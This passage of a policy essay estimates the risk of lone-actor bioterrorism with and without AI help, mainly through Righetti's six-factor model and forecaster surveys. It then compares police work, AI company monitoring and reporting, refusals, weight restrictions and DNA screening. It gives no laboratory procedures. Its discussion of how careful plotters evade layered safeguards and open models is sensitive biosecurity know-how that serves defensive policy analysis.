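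Progress in laboratory automation would also be a sign if an agent could move a procedure into a laboratory it had never used, notice that the procedure had stopped working, and find and fix the cause with only a beginner to help. Another sign might be a laboratory for hire discovering that a customer it took for a company was one person using agents to write all the correspondence.

Police files could provide the most direct evidence if they showed that a lone plotter had overcome a problem that had stopped whole teams, and contained no sign of a human adviser.

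## How can evidence about actors and models be combined in one estimate?

Few such files are likely to become public, so anyone who needs an estimate now has to combine separate evidence about attackers and AI models. In GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti does this for an epidemic that a lone actor starts on purpose. He puts its probability at about 0.15% a year without much help from AI, and about 1% if AI models became good enough to coach science graduates through the laboratory work. He counts up to five people working together as a lone actor, and defines an epidemic as a contagious outbreak that causes more than 10,000 deaths within three years.

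### Six numbers multiplied together

The calculation behind these figures is short:

Expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with a certain level of education and enough money to equip a small laboratory. L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a good laboratory if nobody interfered. O is the share of those people who could also manage it in real life, where they would have to set up in secret, avoid the police and release the virus. R is the share who would try in a given year, E is the chance that a release starts an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does.

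Righetti estimates the first four numbers separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else who could afford to try.

| | Biology doctorates | STEM graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success (L) | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
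| Operational success (O) | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year (R) | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Chance of an epidemic (E) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly risk of an epidemic | 0.117% | 0.031% | 0.005% |

For the biologists, 150,000 × 20% × 65% gives 19,500 people who could carry out an attack. At 0.3 per million, about 0.006 of them would try in a given year, and a fifth of those attempts would start an epidemic. Adding the three groups gives 0.15% a year, or one epidemic in about 650 years. (The report's summary table gives operational rates of 67%, 33% and 33% and labels them as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the calculation treats them as success rates.)

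People with biology doctorates are fewer than one in 1,000 of the people in the table but account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk, because hardly anyone else could do the laboratory work without help.

### Where the numbers come from

The number of people is the most reliable estimate, since Righetti scaled it up from American degree and wealth statistics to the whole world. Laboratory success is much less certain. Some of the experts he interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle with an unfamiliar virus, while others thought most novices could succeed with online courses. An earlier panel of 12 experts had put the chance of success at 0% to 5% for novices and 55% to 75% for highly skilled people. A larger survey by Williams and colleagues (2025), *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, implied about 1% for novices and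 11% for highly skilled people. Righetti also used error rates from other skilled work, such as surgery and flying gliders, as a rough check.

Laboratory success depends on how long people keep trying. Klempner gives no source for the rule that half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort doubles, but Righetti arrives at the same rule and gives some evidence for it. He looked at how long past plotters had prepared, asked forecasters, and compared the results with studies of dieting, gym membership and New Year's resolutions. The forecasters expected people to give up faster in the later stages than the rule implies. They thought about 5% of those who put in one month would last a year and 1% would last two, whereas the rule gives 8% and 4%.

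By the forecasters' estimates, 85% of the STEM graduates who succeed would have worked for at least six months, but few would-be attackers are that patient. For many more of them to succeed, an AI model would have to speed up the work enough that people who would otherwise quit after three to six months could finish in that time.

Righetti estimates the chance of operational success by comparing the task with others that require secrecy. In one database, terrorists succeeded in 263 of 581 attempts to obtain a CBRN weapon, but lone actors who wanted biological agents succeeded in only 10 of 48. In another study, only five of 23 sophisticated heists failed, though such robbers are probably better organised than most lone terrorists. For STEM graduates who could do the laboratory work, Righetti gives a 50% chance of operational success in his text but uses 26% in his table and calculations.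 If the chance were 50% for everyone without a doctorate, the risk would be about 0.19% without AI help and nearly 2% with it.

The 20% chance of an epidemic is his own judgement, based largely on private conversations. He withholds some of the reasoning because it could help an attacker. He bases the death toll on natural epidemics, using an average of 2.5 million and a range from 100,000 to 10 million.

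### How many people would try?

R is the hardest number to estimate because no terrorist is known to have caused an epidemic. Righetti counts someone as trying if they put in at least a month of serious work in a given year. He then looks at reference classes, which are groups of similar events that have happened often enough to count.

| Evidence | Attempts per million people a year | How it bears on epidemic attacks |
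|---|---|---|
| People recorded as seeking biological agents, 1993–2024 | 0.01, for STEM graduates | Closest match, but few wanted an epidemic |
| Plots to kill a US president | 0.1 or 0.0025 | Roughly as rare, in his judgement |
| Murder-suicides by airline pilots | 0.3, among pilots | At least ten times too high |
| Extreme beliefs, and how often people act on them | 0.00002 to 0.01 | Lower bound |
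| Survey of experts and forecasters | 0.01 to 100, for STEM graduates | Upper bound |

The closest match comes from a database with 13 cases of people seeking biological agents other than toxins. At least half of those whose education was known had a degree. Dividing six or seven cases by about 21 million graduates and 30 years gives one case per 100 million graduates a year. This figure is too high because few of these people wanted to start an epidemic, but it also omits an unknown number of plots that never reached the database. Righetti assumes that the two errors roughly cancel out.

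The presidential plots have two rates because his main table contains a mistake. It divides the 32 plots since the Second World War by 400 million person-years (a person-year is one person for one year). His appendix divides them by the person-years of the whole adult population over the whole period and gets one plot per 400 million person-years. The appendix is right, since an average of 175 million adults over nearly 80 years comes to about 14 billion person-years. The correct rate is about a fortieth of the one in the main table.

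Righetti's belief-based estimate starts with the number of Americans who hold apocalyptic, misanthropic or radical environmental views that could justify an epidemic. He puts this at about 450,000, partly by comparing the sizes of online forums, a method he admits is highly imperfect. He then applies the rates at which people with other extreme views turn to violence. He treats the result as a minimum because it leaves out anyone who would attack for personal reasons.

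The survey answers were far higher. Two respondents' answers implied one attempt a year for every 1,000 people. Righetti calls this rate absurd and thinks they may have misread the question. He therefore gives the survey less weight than the reference classes.

His estimate for STEM graduates still ranges from 0.003 to 0.3 attempts per million people a year, a factor of 100. His appendix concludes with one attempt per billion people a year, or 0.001 per million. That is below the bottom of the range and a thirtieth of the rate he uses for STEM graduates. He does not expect further research to narrow the uncertainty much.

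People judge very small probabilities badly. Few can say whether an event should happen once in 1,000 years or once in 10,000, and no record is long enough to check their estimates against. Public records also miss many plots. The United States has had about eight publicly known ricin cases this century, or about one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Motives also change. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, so a rate from one decade may not hold in the next.

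Righetti gives biologists ten times the rate of STEM graduates because they are more aware of the option and more likely to succeed at it. The FBI's case against Bruce Ivins fits this view, but he is only one example. Four reviewers of the estimates thought technically educated people were less likely to radicalise, while two thought they were more likely to. This disagreement matters a great deal because biologists account for most of the baseline risk.

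### What AI changes in the calculation

The AI scenario depends on two test results that no one has yet reported. In the first, a randomised trial finds that AI increases by 10 percentage points the share of STEM graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza within three months. The trial by Hong and colleagues, which tested simpler tasks with AI models from mid-2025, found no significant gain. In the second, STEM graduates with AI write attack plans that score 7 out of 9 with judges chosen by the American security community. Teams with only the internet scored about 3.5 in RAND's planning exercise.

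Righetti raises the STEM graduates' laboratory success rate from 1% to 11% to match the imagined trial, then makes further changes that he thinks would follow. The table adds the changes one at a time.

| Change | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15% |
| STEM graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Other people's rises from 0.05% to 1% | 0.56% |
| Biologists' rises from 20% to 40% | 0.68% |
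| People without doctorates become twice as willing to try | 1.13% |

Only the rise to 0.47% follows directly from the trial result. The rest of the increase comes from Righetti's judgement about people the trial would not include and about how would-be attackers would react to news that the work had become easier. A trial that exactly met the threshold would therefore justify saying that the risk had tripled, but not that it had risen sevenfold without additional assumptions about people.

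Righetti leaves operational success at 26% in the table, despite the better attack plans. He assumes that AI would help people with the operational side, but that those who needed AI to get through the laboratory work would be less capable on average than those who didn't. He treats these two effects as cancelling out.

His published figure for this scenario is 1.05%, slightly lower than the 1.13% here, because he ran 100,000 simulations that drew each number from a range instead of using single values. In those simulations, the baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 1.4%, and the risk with AI anywhere from 0.15% to 13%. Much of the uncertainty is about how many people would try, and if that number is low in one scenario it is low in the other as well, so the overlap between the ranges doesn't mean that AI might make no difference.

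Righetti's central estimates are 2,000 deaths a year without AI help and 14,000 with it. Multiplying the single values instead gives about 3,800 and 28,000. These are higher because the average of 2.5 million deaths includes rare, enormous epidemics, which raise an average much more than they raise the median of many simulations. None of these figures describes a typical year, in which nobody would die this way.

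He also considers a scenario in which AI or another tool helps find a virus that could cause an outbreak as bad as COVID-19. The number of people able to make a virus stays the same, and the yearly risk rises only to 1.3%. Expected deaths rise much more, to 52,000 a year, mainly because he assumes an epidemic would kill four times as many people.

### The level of risk and the change in risk

Someone who doubts that many people want to start an epidemic can put lower rates of trying into the same calculation.

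| Assumption about who would try | Without AI help | With AI help | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's rates | 0.15% | 1.13% | 7 times |
| Every rate is ten times lower | 0.015% | 0.11% | 7 times |
| AI does not make anyone more willing | 0.15% | 0.68% | 4 times |
| Only the biologists' rate is ten times lower | 0.05% | 0.92% | 19 times |
| Only the other two groups' rates are ten times lower | 0.12% | 0.32% | 3 times |

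If every rate is ten times lower, both risks fall tenfold, but AI still multiplies the risk by seven. A terrorism scholar who thinks almost nobody would try and an evaluator who thinks AI would help a great deal can therefore both be right. In this calculation, the estimated level of risk comes from evidence about actors, and much of the estimated change due to AI comes from evidence about capability.

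The trial result determines only part of the change in risk, as the last three rows show. AI adds most to the danger if the people who want to attack currently lack the skill. If they are mostly expert biologists, the same result implies a much smaller increase, because many of them could already do the work. Laboratory trials can't show which kind of person is more likely to attempt an attack.

The level matters because most decisions depend on the absolute increase in harm. With Righetti's rates, the AI scenario adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. He converts these to about $100 billion and concludes that the scenario meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If every rate of trying were ten times lower, the same AI model would add 1,200 expected deaths a year, or about $10 billion, and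 the case that it met the definition would be much harder to make. Rates that low are within his uncertainty, since the bottom of his range for STEM graduates is a tenth of the value he uses.

A large multiplier still matters when the initial risk is low, because several increases in a row can turn a negligible risk into a serious one if AI models keep improving. Two sevenfold increases would raise even the 0.015% estimate to about 0.7% a year.

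### What other forecasters thought

In the spring of 2025, Righetti asked six specialists, including Gary Ackerman and Kathleen Vogel, and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) to put their own numbers into the calculation. Their middle estimates, taken together, put the yearly risk at 0.1% without AI help and 0.6% with it, and expected deaths at 2,000 and 8,000 respectively.

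This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before they answered, and people tend to stay close to a number they have just seen. Righetti says he accepted this risk to give them detailed information. Some individual answers were so far apart that one reviewer's highest plausible value was below another's lowest. The group's uncertainty also grew with each step of the calculation, from about a factor of ten for the number of capable people to about a factor of 1,000 for the number of deaths.

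Williams and colleagues provide a more independent check, because their respondents had not seen Righetti's estimates. The study came from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, and surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, and raised this to 1.5% if AI models reached several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

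Experts therefore thought that capability results should change a risk estimate a good deal, but by less than Righetti's sevenfold increase. The survey's death threshold was ten times Righetti's, but the survey counted epidemics caused by a group, a state or a laboratory accident. An AI model that helps a terrorist may have little effect on how often accidents happen, which could be one reason for the smaller increase.

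The survey's condition is also much easier to meet than the one in Righetti's scenario. AI models already beat individual experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. A forecaster who raises the risk fivefold because of a written test assumes that a good part of the AI model's knowledge will carry over to the laboratory.

Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices in the Hong trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results came out. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would finish the core tasks using only the internet, and 27% would if they also had AI. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%, while superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. The groups were small,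 so the differences between them may be partly due to chance.

After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters gave new estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The disappointing result for AI therefore lowered the estimated risk only modestly. That seems reasonable, because most of the risk the forecasters saw did not depend on AI models from 2025 helping beginners.

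Parry and colleagues also asked how the risk would change if a repeat of the trial with newer AI models found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. This fivefold gain in laboratory success slightly more than doubled the median risk, from 0.3% to 0.7%. In Righetti's calculation, the risk would similarly double, from 0.15% to 0.30%, if everyone without a doctorate became five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory and nothing else changed. The increase is less than fivefold because the biologists, who account for most of the baseline risk, are no more dangerous than before.

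The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. After seeing the 2025 results, they predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a repeat in 2026 and 11% in a repeat in 2030. Those predictions could easily be too low, since AI models have improved on written tests faster than most forecasters expected.

### Does the arithmetic hide too many guesses?

Several reviewers objected that the six numbers are not independent. As with Mueller's list of obstacles to nuclear terrorism, anyone who gets past one step is probably better than average at the next, so multiplying average success rates would make the risk look too low. Righetti replies that he estimates operational success only for people who have already succeeded in the laboratory, and sets it higher for that reason. He made this adjustment by judgement to keep the calculation simple. One reviewer still objected that a good scientist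 may be terrible at security, and another didn't know how to separate laboratory success from operational success.

The combined estimate could be too high because the laboratory rates describe ordinary graduates, while the people who would try to start an epidemic may be less stable, less patient or worse at judging advice. Righetti partly accounts for this by asking how long would-be attackers persist. But if attackers also get less out of an AI model than the paid volunteers in a trial do, the trial will overstate both the attackers' ability and how much AI adds to it.

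Willingness to try may also depend on the chance of success. Righetti accounts for this by doubling the rate of attempts among people without doctorates, but he has no data on the size of the effect, which could matter more than anything else in the calculation. If only STEM graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only their rate of attempts rises to one per million, expected deaths stay below 33,000, but if both rise, the total exceeds 100,000.

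The calculation also leaves out organised groups such as Aum Shinrikyo and Islamic State, so it can't show whether AI would help a group more than a lone actor. It covers only some insiders. It includes a biologist who builds a virus alone but not one who steals a dangerous microbe from an employer, and it would exclude the anthrax letters because anthrax does not spread from person to person.

Righetti says he chose a narrow case so that he could study it in depth, and that other attackers and weapons need their own analysis. He picked lone actors because they are among the least capable attackers today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference. He suggests treating his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from such AI models. Adding other attackers can only increase the total, so this would be right if his numbers for lone actors were accurate. But if his estimate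 of how many people would try is 30 times too high, the total could be lower than his estimate for lone actors.

The objection that precise results can disguise guesses is harder to answer. A reader who remembers only "0.15% to 1%" may not realise that the result includes a guess about human motives that could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Even the effect of AI on laboratory skill is difficult to measure. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports from an expert workshop that uncertain data, differences between settings and tacit knowledge make it hard to set a credible baseline.

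Righetti accepts that his estimates rely heavily on judgement. He argues that companies and governments have to make decisions anyway, and that a simple calculation with published ranges lets people see where they disagree. Anyone can change the numbers in an online version. His mistake about presidential plots shows how easily a wrong number can pass through months of review, but readers can find and correct it only because he published his working instead of simply calling the risk "significant".

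Publishing the numbers separately also shows who could improve each one. Researchers can measure laboratory success with larger trials and newer AI models. They can do much less to estimate the rate of attempts, because the best evidence is in police and intelligence files. Righetti thinks government agencies with access to such files may be able to narrow the range of estimates for that rate.

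## Should countermeasures focus on attackers or on AI models?

Righetti's calculation multiplies its factors, so halving any one of them halves the expected deaths. Police and intelligence work mainly lowers the number of people who try and the share who can act without getting caught. Safeguards on AI models lower the share who can do the laboratory work. Controls on materials make the practical side of a plot harder, and public health measures limit how far a disease spreads and how many people it kills. Since the same proportional cut to any factor has the same effect, the choice among these measures depends on how far each can reduce the factor it targets, what it costs, and whether it also works against guns and bombs.

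| Measure | How it stops a plot | Whom or what it misses | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and informants | Police find plotters through their contacts, messages and purchases | People who confide in nobody | Surveillance of innocent people, stings that may create plots |
| Insider-threat programmes | Employers notice trouble among staff with dangerous access | Outsiders, and insiders who seem well | Staff may hide illness to keep their jobs |
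| Prevention of radicalisation | Families, teachers or counsellors turn someone away from violence | People who refuse help | Suspicion of whole communities |
| Refusals | The model withholds dangerous help | Experts, and users of other models | Researchers lose useful answers |
| Monitoring of users | The company bans or reports a suspicious user | Users of downloaded models | Lost privacy, false alarms |
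| Verified access | Only approved users get the riskiest models | Insiders at approved organisations | Delay, and exclusion of small laboratories |
| Withholding model weights | The developer keeps its other safeguards in force | Users of rival open models | Less independent research, more power for a few companies |
| Screening of DNA orders | Suppliers check what customers order and who they are | Attackers who need no made-to-order DNA | Expense and delay for laboratories |
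| Control of materials | Sellers refuse or report suspicious purchases | Insiders, and people who switch weapons | Burdens on industry and farming |
| Public health defences | Doctors detect and treat an outbreak early | Guns and bombs | Money, though the defences also help against natural disease |

### What lone actors give away

Informants are most useful against groups. Smith, Roberts and colleagues (2014), in *Patterns of Lone Actor Terrorism in the United States*, note that extremist movements frustrated the police by encouraging people to act without leaders or cells, which left no group to infiltrate. Lone actors are therefore the hardest case for countermeasures that focus on attackers. Yet RUSI (2016), a British defence institute, studied 120 lone actors from across Europe and concluded that they are easier to detect than people assume, because they often announce their intentions.

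Studies disagree widely about how often this happens, mainly because they count different things. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) examined 55 lone actors in Europe and North America. Of these, 86% had told somebody about their extreme beliefs, and 58% had made others suspect that they were involved in something potentially violent. A third had expressed a wish to carry out an unspecified attack, and 26% had revealed a specific intention, such as killing a particular person.

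Hamm and Spaaij (2015), in *Lone Wolf Terrorism in America*, found that 76% of American lone actors between 2001 and 2013 "broadcast" their intent. Their definition includes statements that only imply an attack is coming, and messages sent hours beforehand. One of their examples is Paul Ciancia, who opened fire at Los Angeles airport in November 2013. That morning he had texted his brother suggesting that he was about to kill himself. His father called the police, but officers reached his home about 45 minutes after the shooting began. The text counts as broadcasting, but nobody could have used it to work out his target in time.

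The nearest equivalent in Schuurman's study is the share of people who revealed a specific intention or wished for an unspecified attack, which is between 33% and 59%, depending on how many did both. In RUSI's European cases, 46% of lone actors leaked something, but only about a fifth of those, or roughly one lone actor in ten, shared details of the attack. In an FBI study of 52 lone offenders, summarised by HSToday, somebody else knew about the planning or preparation in about a quarter of cases. So a large majority of lone actors show that something is wrong, but perhaps only 10% to 30% reveal a plan that police could act on.

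Even these figures may be too high. Schuurman and colleagues chose mostly cases with plentiful information about the planning, and a man who tells nobody leaves less information behind. They warn that the few who take security seriously, such as Anders Breivik, may be both the most dangerous and the hardest to find. (Only 26% of their lone actors took any steps to keep the plot secret, and most kept their weapons at home.)

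Lone actors also stay free for longer than members of groups. According to START, the University of Maryland research centre that published the brief by Smith and colleagues, group members were arrested an average of 370 days after their first preparatory act, compared with more than 1,900 days (over five years) for lone actors. *The Emergence of Lone Wolf Terrorism* (Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues, 2015), a related study of 268 people charged by American federal prosecutors, found that lone actors took fewer preparatory steps and travelled further to take them. The study suggests that where and when lone actors prepare may help them avoid arrest.

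The five-year figure measures time until arrest, which can include years of freedom after a first attack, so it doesn't show that a typical lone actor plans an attack for five years. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", carried out 16 bombings over 17 years. If nine people were each arrested after 370 days, adding a tenth who lasted 17 years would raise the average to about 950 days. Planning for a single attack can be much shorter. NIJ, the research arm of the US Justice Department, found an average of 92 days for ten attacks by international terrorists in the United States and 14 days for attacks by environmental extremists. It also notes that much of the preparation isn't a crime, so police who notice it may have no grounds for an arrest.

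People who reveal so much avoid arrest for so long partly because they usually tell someone other than the police. In Schuurman's sample, 49% had some contact with the authorities while preparing, often over unrelated offences, but only 27% were under suspicion of terrorism. Relatives and friends may not take a threat seriously, or may not want to ruin the life of someone they love. Giving them someone to call who can offer help as well as make an arrest could therefore catch more plots than further surveillance would.

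Informants and undercover officers can still reach a lone extremist by posing as allies. Of the 60 post-2001 American cases that Hamm and Spaaij found, 15 were such stings. Hamm and Spaaij left the stings out of their main analysis because a plot that involves an undercover agent is no longer the work of one person. Some of the 15 suspects would probably have found another way to attack, while others might never have done more than talk. A court deciding whether the police broke the law can't observe what the suspect would have done without them.

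### Screening for a very rare intention

The leakage studies look back at known attackers, but police have to judge from a threatening message whether its author will attack. Schuurman and colleagues acknowledge that far more people make such threats than carry them out.

Suppose an AI company has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning a mass killing. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The company's software flags 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. Then

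P(plotter, if flagged) = (*s* × *b*) / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

where *b* is the share of users who are plotters, *s* is the share of plotters the software flags, and *f* is the share of innocent users it flags. With *b* at one in a million, the answer is about 0.1%. The software finds 99 of the 100 plotters, along with about 100,000 innocent people.

Further checks can shrink the list. Suppose the company's reviewers clear 99% of the innocent people but also 10% of the plotters. The police then look for evidence such as weapons or a rented workspace, and clear 95% of the remaining innocent people and 20% of the remaining plotters.

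| After this stage | Plotters on the list | Innocent people on the list | Share who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Company's reviewers | 89 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Police | 71 | 50 | 59% |

At 15 minutes per conversation, the company's review would take about 25,000 hours, or 14 people working for a year, which a large company could easily afford. If the software instead sent all these conversations straight to the police, who spent 20 hours on each person, the police would need about 1,100 officers. Even with all the checks, 50 innocent people would remain under serious suspicion and 29 plotters would be missed.

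The checks work this well only if each one uses different evidence. Schuurman and colleagues recommend looking for capability as well as intent, because many people threaten violence but few also acquire the means. A reviewer who sees only the conversation the software flagged adds less. CSIS warns that officials may defer to a computer's score even when the evidence behind it is weak. If the reviewers cleared only half of the innocent people, they would refer the other 50,000 to the police.

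Screening for a biological plot would be even harder. The rate that *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses for science graduates implies that about three of the 100 million users would try to start an epidemic in a given year. The same three checks would produce a list of about two of them and 50 innocent people. Such a list might be acceptable for a discreet inquiry but would be a terrible basis for arrests.

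### When should an AI company call the police?

A plotter who tells no friend or relative may still ask a chatbot for help, and the chatbot's company can then hold the only evidence of the plot. GNET describes a growing number of extremist incidents involving AI in 2025 and 2026, and reports that ordinary counterterrorism monitoring nearly always missed the AI use. Counting these incidents overstates how often monitoring fails, because plots that the police stop early are less likely to become public. The incidents still suggest that AI companies sometimes see signs that the police don't.

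The rules leave companies considerable discretion. American law allows a provider to give the authorities a user's messages without a warrant if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, but does not require it to. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens somebody's life or safety. Legislators wrote it mainly for websites and social media, so how it applies to private conversations with a chatbot is less clear. Heath notes that other European and British rules require platforms to remove terrorist content, which does little about a question that a user asks a chatbot in private.

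Companies therefore set their own thresholds for reporting. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its reviewers might refer a user to the police if they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Two months earlier, it had banned a Canadian teenager's ChatGPT account after its systems flagged conversations about gun violence. Employees discussed telling the police, but the company decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent threat. In February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then contacted the police, and later said that it had loosened its reporting criteria and would now report such an account.

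The case is a strong argument against requiring an imminent threat before reporting a user to the police, since people can reveal an interest in violence months before they choose a date. It is weaker evidence that a report would have prevented the killings, because the police would still have had to judge how serious the teenager was. It also does not show how many other users wrote similar things and harmed nobody. A ban did not keep the teenager off ChatGPT, since OpenAI later found a second account.

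In other cases the public learned about the AI conversations only after an attack. According to CSIS, Indian investigators allege that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making an explosive device. Like the chat records in the Palm Springs case, this evidence helps prosecutors but doesn't show whether the company could have recognised the plot in time. Anthropic reported the 2025 espionage campaign to the authorities while still investigating it, but hackers who attack dozens of organisations leave a clearer pattern than one person asking about chemistry.

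A lower threshold for reporting users to the police would catch more plotters and more innocent people. Novelists, students and people with frightening thoughts they would never act on all write things that look alarming out of context. Some would stop asking for help if they expected a visit from the police, and a serious plotter who knew the rules could move to a model on his own computer. Reporting also raises a constitutional concern, because police normally need a judge's approval to search private messages, but a company that searches everybody's messages and passes on the results can give them much the same information without it. Independent audits and judicial review, which CSIS recommends for AI surveillance by governments, would make sense for these referrals too.

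Heath proposes a channel through which AI companies, online platforms and governments would share intelligence on how terrorists use AI. Analysts would check the intelligence, and participants would receive the results. The channel could be part of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body through which companies already share digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. Fingerprints can identify a known video but not a new way of misusing a model, so Heath wants the channel to cover patterns of misuse as well. He leaves open how companies should report individual suspects.

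This would help with a group like Boko Haram, whose members used six companies' chatbots, because one company could learn from what another had noticed. Rebecca Hersman, a security expert quoted in the Washington Examiner, has proposed a government "fusion center" for the same reason. Such a centre could also give developers the government intelligence that War on the Rocks recommends they receive. Sharing patterns threatens privacy much less than sharing names. But companies would use the patterns to flag people, so a badly chosen pattern would produce the same false alarms at every company.

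### How long can safeguards on models last?

Refusals and bans have one large advantage over police work, because a developer can introduce them before anyone knows who the attacker is. A single change also applies to every user of the model. Refusals may even weaken a plotter's resolve. Schuurman and colleagues argue that people seldom stay motivated unless they believe they can succeed, so a plotter who gets no useful help may give up. (He may also try another model.)

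These advantages mostly disappear once people can download a model's weights and run it where the developer can't monitor it. Training can still make an open model more likely to refuse or less able to help. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data, but Chan and colleagues report that other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability.

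Zhang cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. The gap may be smaller for some dangerous skills. When OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on questions about practical laboratory skills. If these gaps persist, safeguards on a closed model with a dangerous ability give society about a year at most to prepare before open models have the same ability. That delay is still useful if governments use it to build other defences.

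Restricting the release of model weights could extend this period. Zhang notes that British and American government bodies have recognised it as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear procedure for deciding when to use it. A decision by one company or country would not bind the others. Restriction would also keep the weights from researchers who want to study the model, and from people who don't want a few companies to control the technology. Because these drawbacks are certain and the benefit depends on competitors doing the same, restriction is easiest to justify when a test reveals an ability that no public model has.

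### What controls on materials can and can't do

DNA synthesis, in which a company makes DNA to a customer's design, is an obvious place for a check because it turns a design on a computer into a physical substance. Companies can screen orders whether the customer got the idea from a closed model, an open one or a textbook. Chan and colleagues warn that many screening systems look for similarity to known dangerous sequences, so they may overlook new designs, and that laboratories can increasingly make DNA on their own machines. Screening also can't help if the attacker already has the microbe, as an insider might. Laboratories therefore also need controls on their own staff, as the anthrax letters showed if the FBI identified the right man.

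Conventional bombings offer some evidence that controlling materials works. Lone actors in the United States killed or injured 234 people with bombs between 1940 and 2000, or nearly four a year, but only six between 2001 and 2013. Hamm and Spaaij suggest that controls on bomb-making materials introduced after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing may explain the drop. The comparison is far from conclusive. A few prolific bombers account for much of the earlier total, and the later one excludes the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which injured hundreds of people, because two brothers carried it out. Lone actors also turned increasingly to guns, so the controls may have saved fewer lives than the fall in bombing casualties suggests. Attackers who couldn't obtain a contagious virus would have no similarly easy substitute.

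### The case for each priority

The best argument for starting with attackers is that nearly all of them use ordinary weapons. An informant or a worried relative can expose a plot whether it involves a knife, a truck or a virus, while making AI models refuse virology questions would do nothing to prevent most terrorist attacks. Group plots are especially vulnerable to detection because they need more people and preparation. But this approach works only if officials follow up what they hear, which the Japanese police failed to do with Aum Shinrikyo, and if they have some reason to look at a particular person.

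Safeguards on models make the most sense against biological weapons, where even one success could be catastrophic and waiting for a suspect to appear is dangerous. They hinder only attackers who need a model's help and can't get it elsewhere. A developer that reaches one of its capability thresholds may still reasonably add safeguards, because it can remove them later if they prove unnecessary.

Zhang describes the usual advice as layers of Swiss cheese, with each layer covering some of the holes in the others. This works less well if the holes line up. In another invented example, 80 of 100 plotters are careless and 20 are careful. Monitoring by AI companies, police informants and screening of orders each stop 60% of the careless plotters and none of the careful ones, so each stops 48% overall. If every plotter had the same 48% chance of being stopped by each measure, independently of the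 others, about 14 would get through. Instead, about 25 get through, including all 20 careful ones.

A fourth measure that relied on the same mistakes would stop only three more. A better addition would be a measure, such as early detection of disease or stocks of medicine, that doesn't depend on the attacker making a mistake. Withholding a dangerous ability from every public model could also hinder careful plotters, as long as they had no other way to get it.
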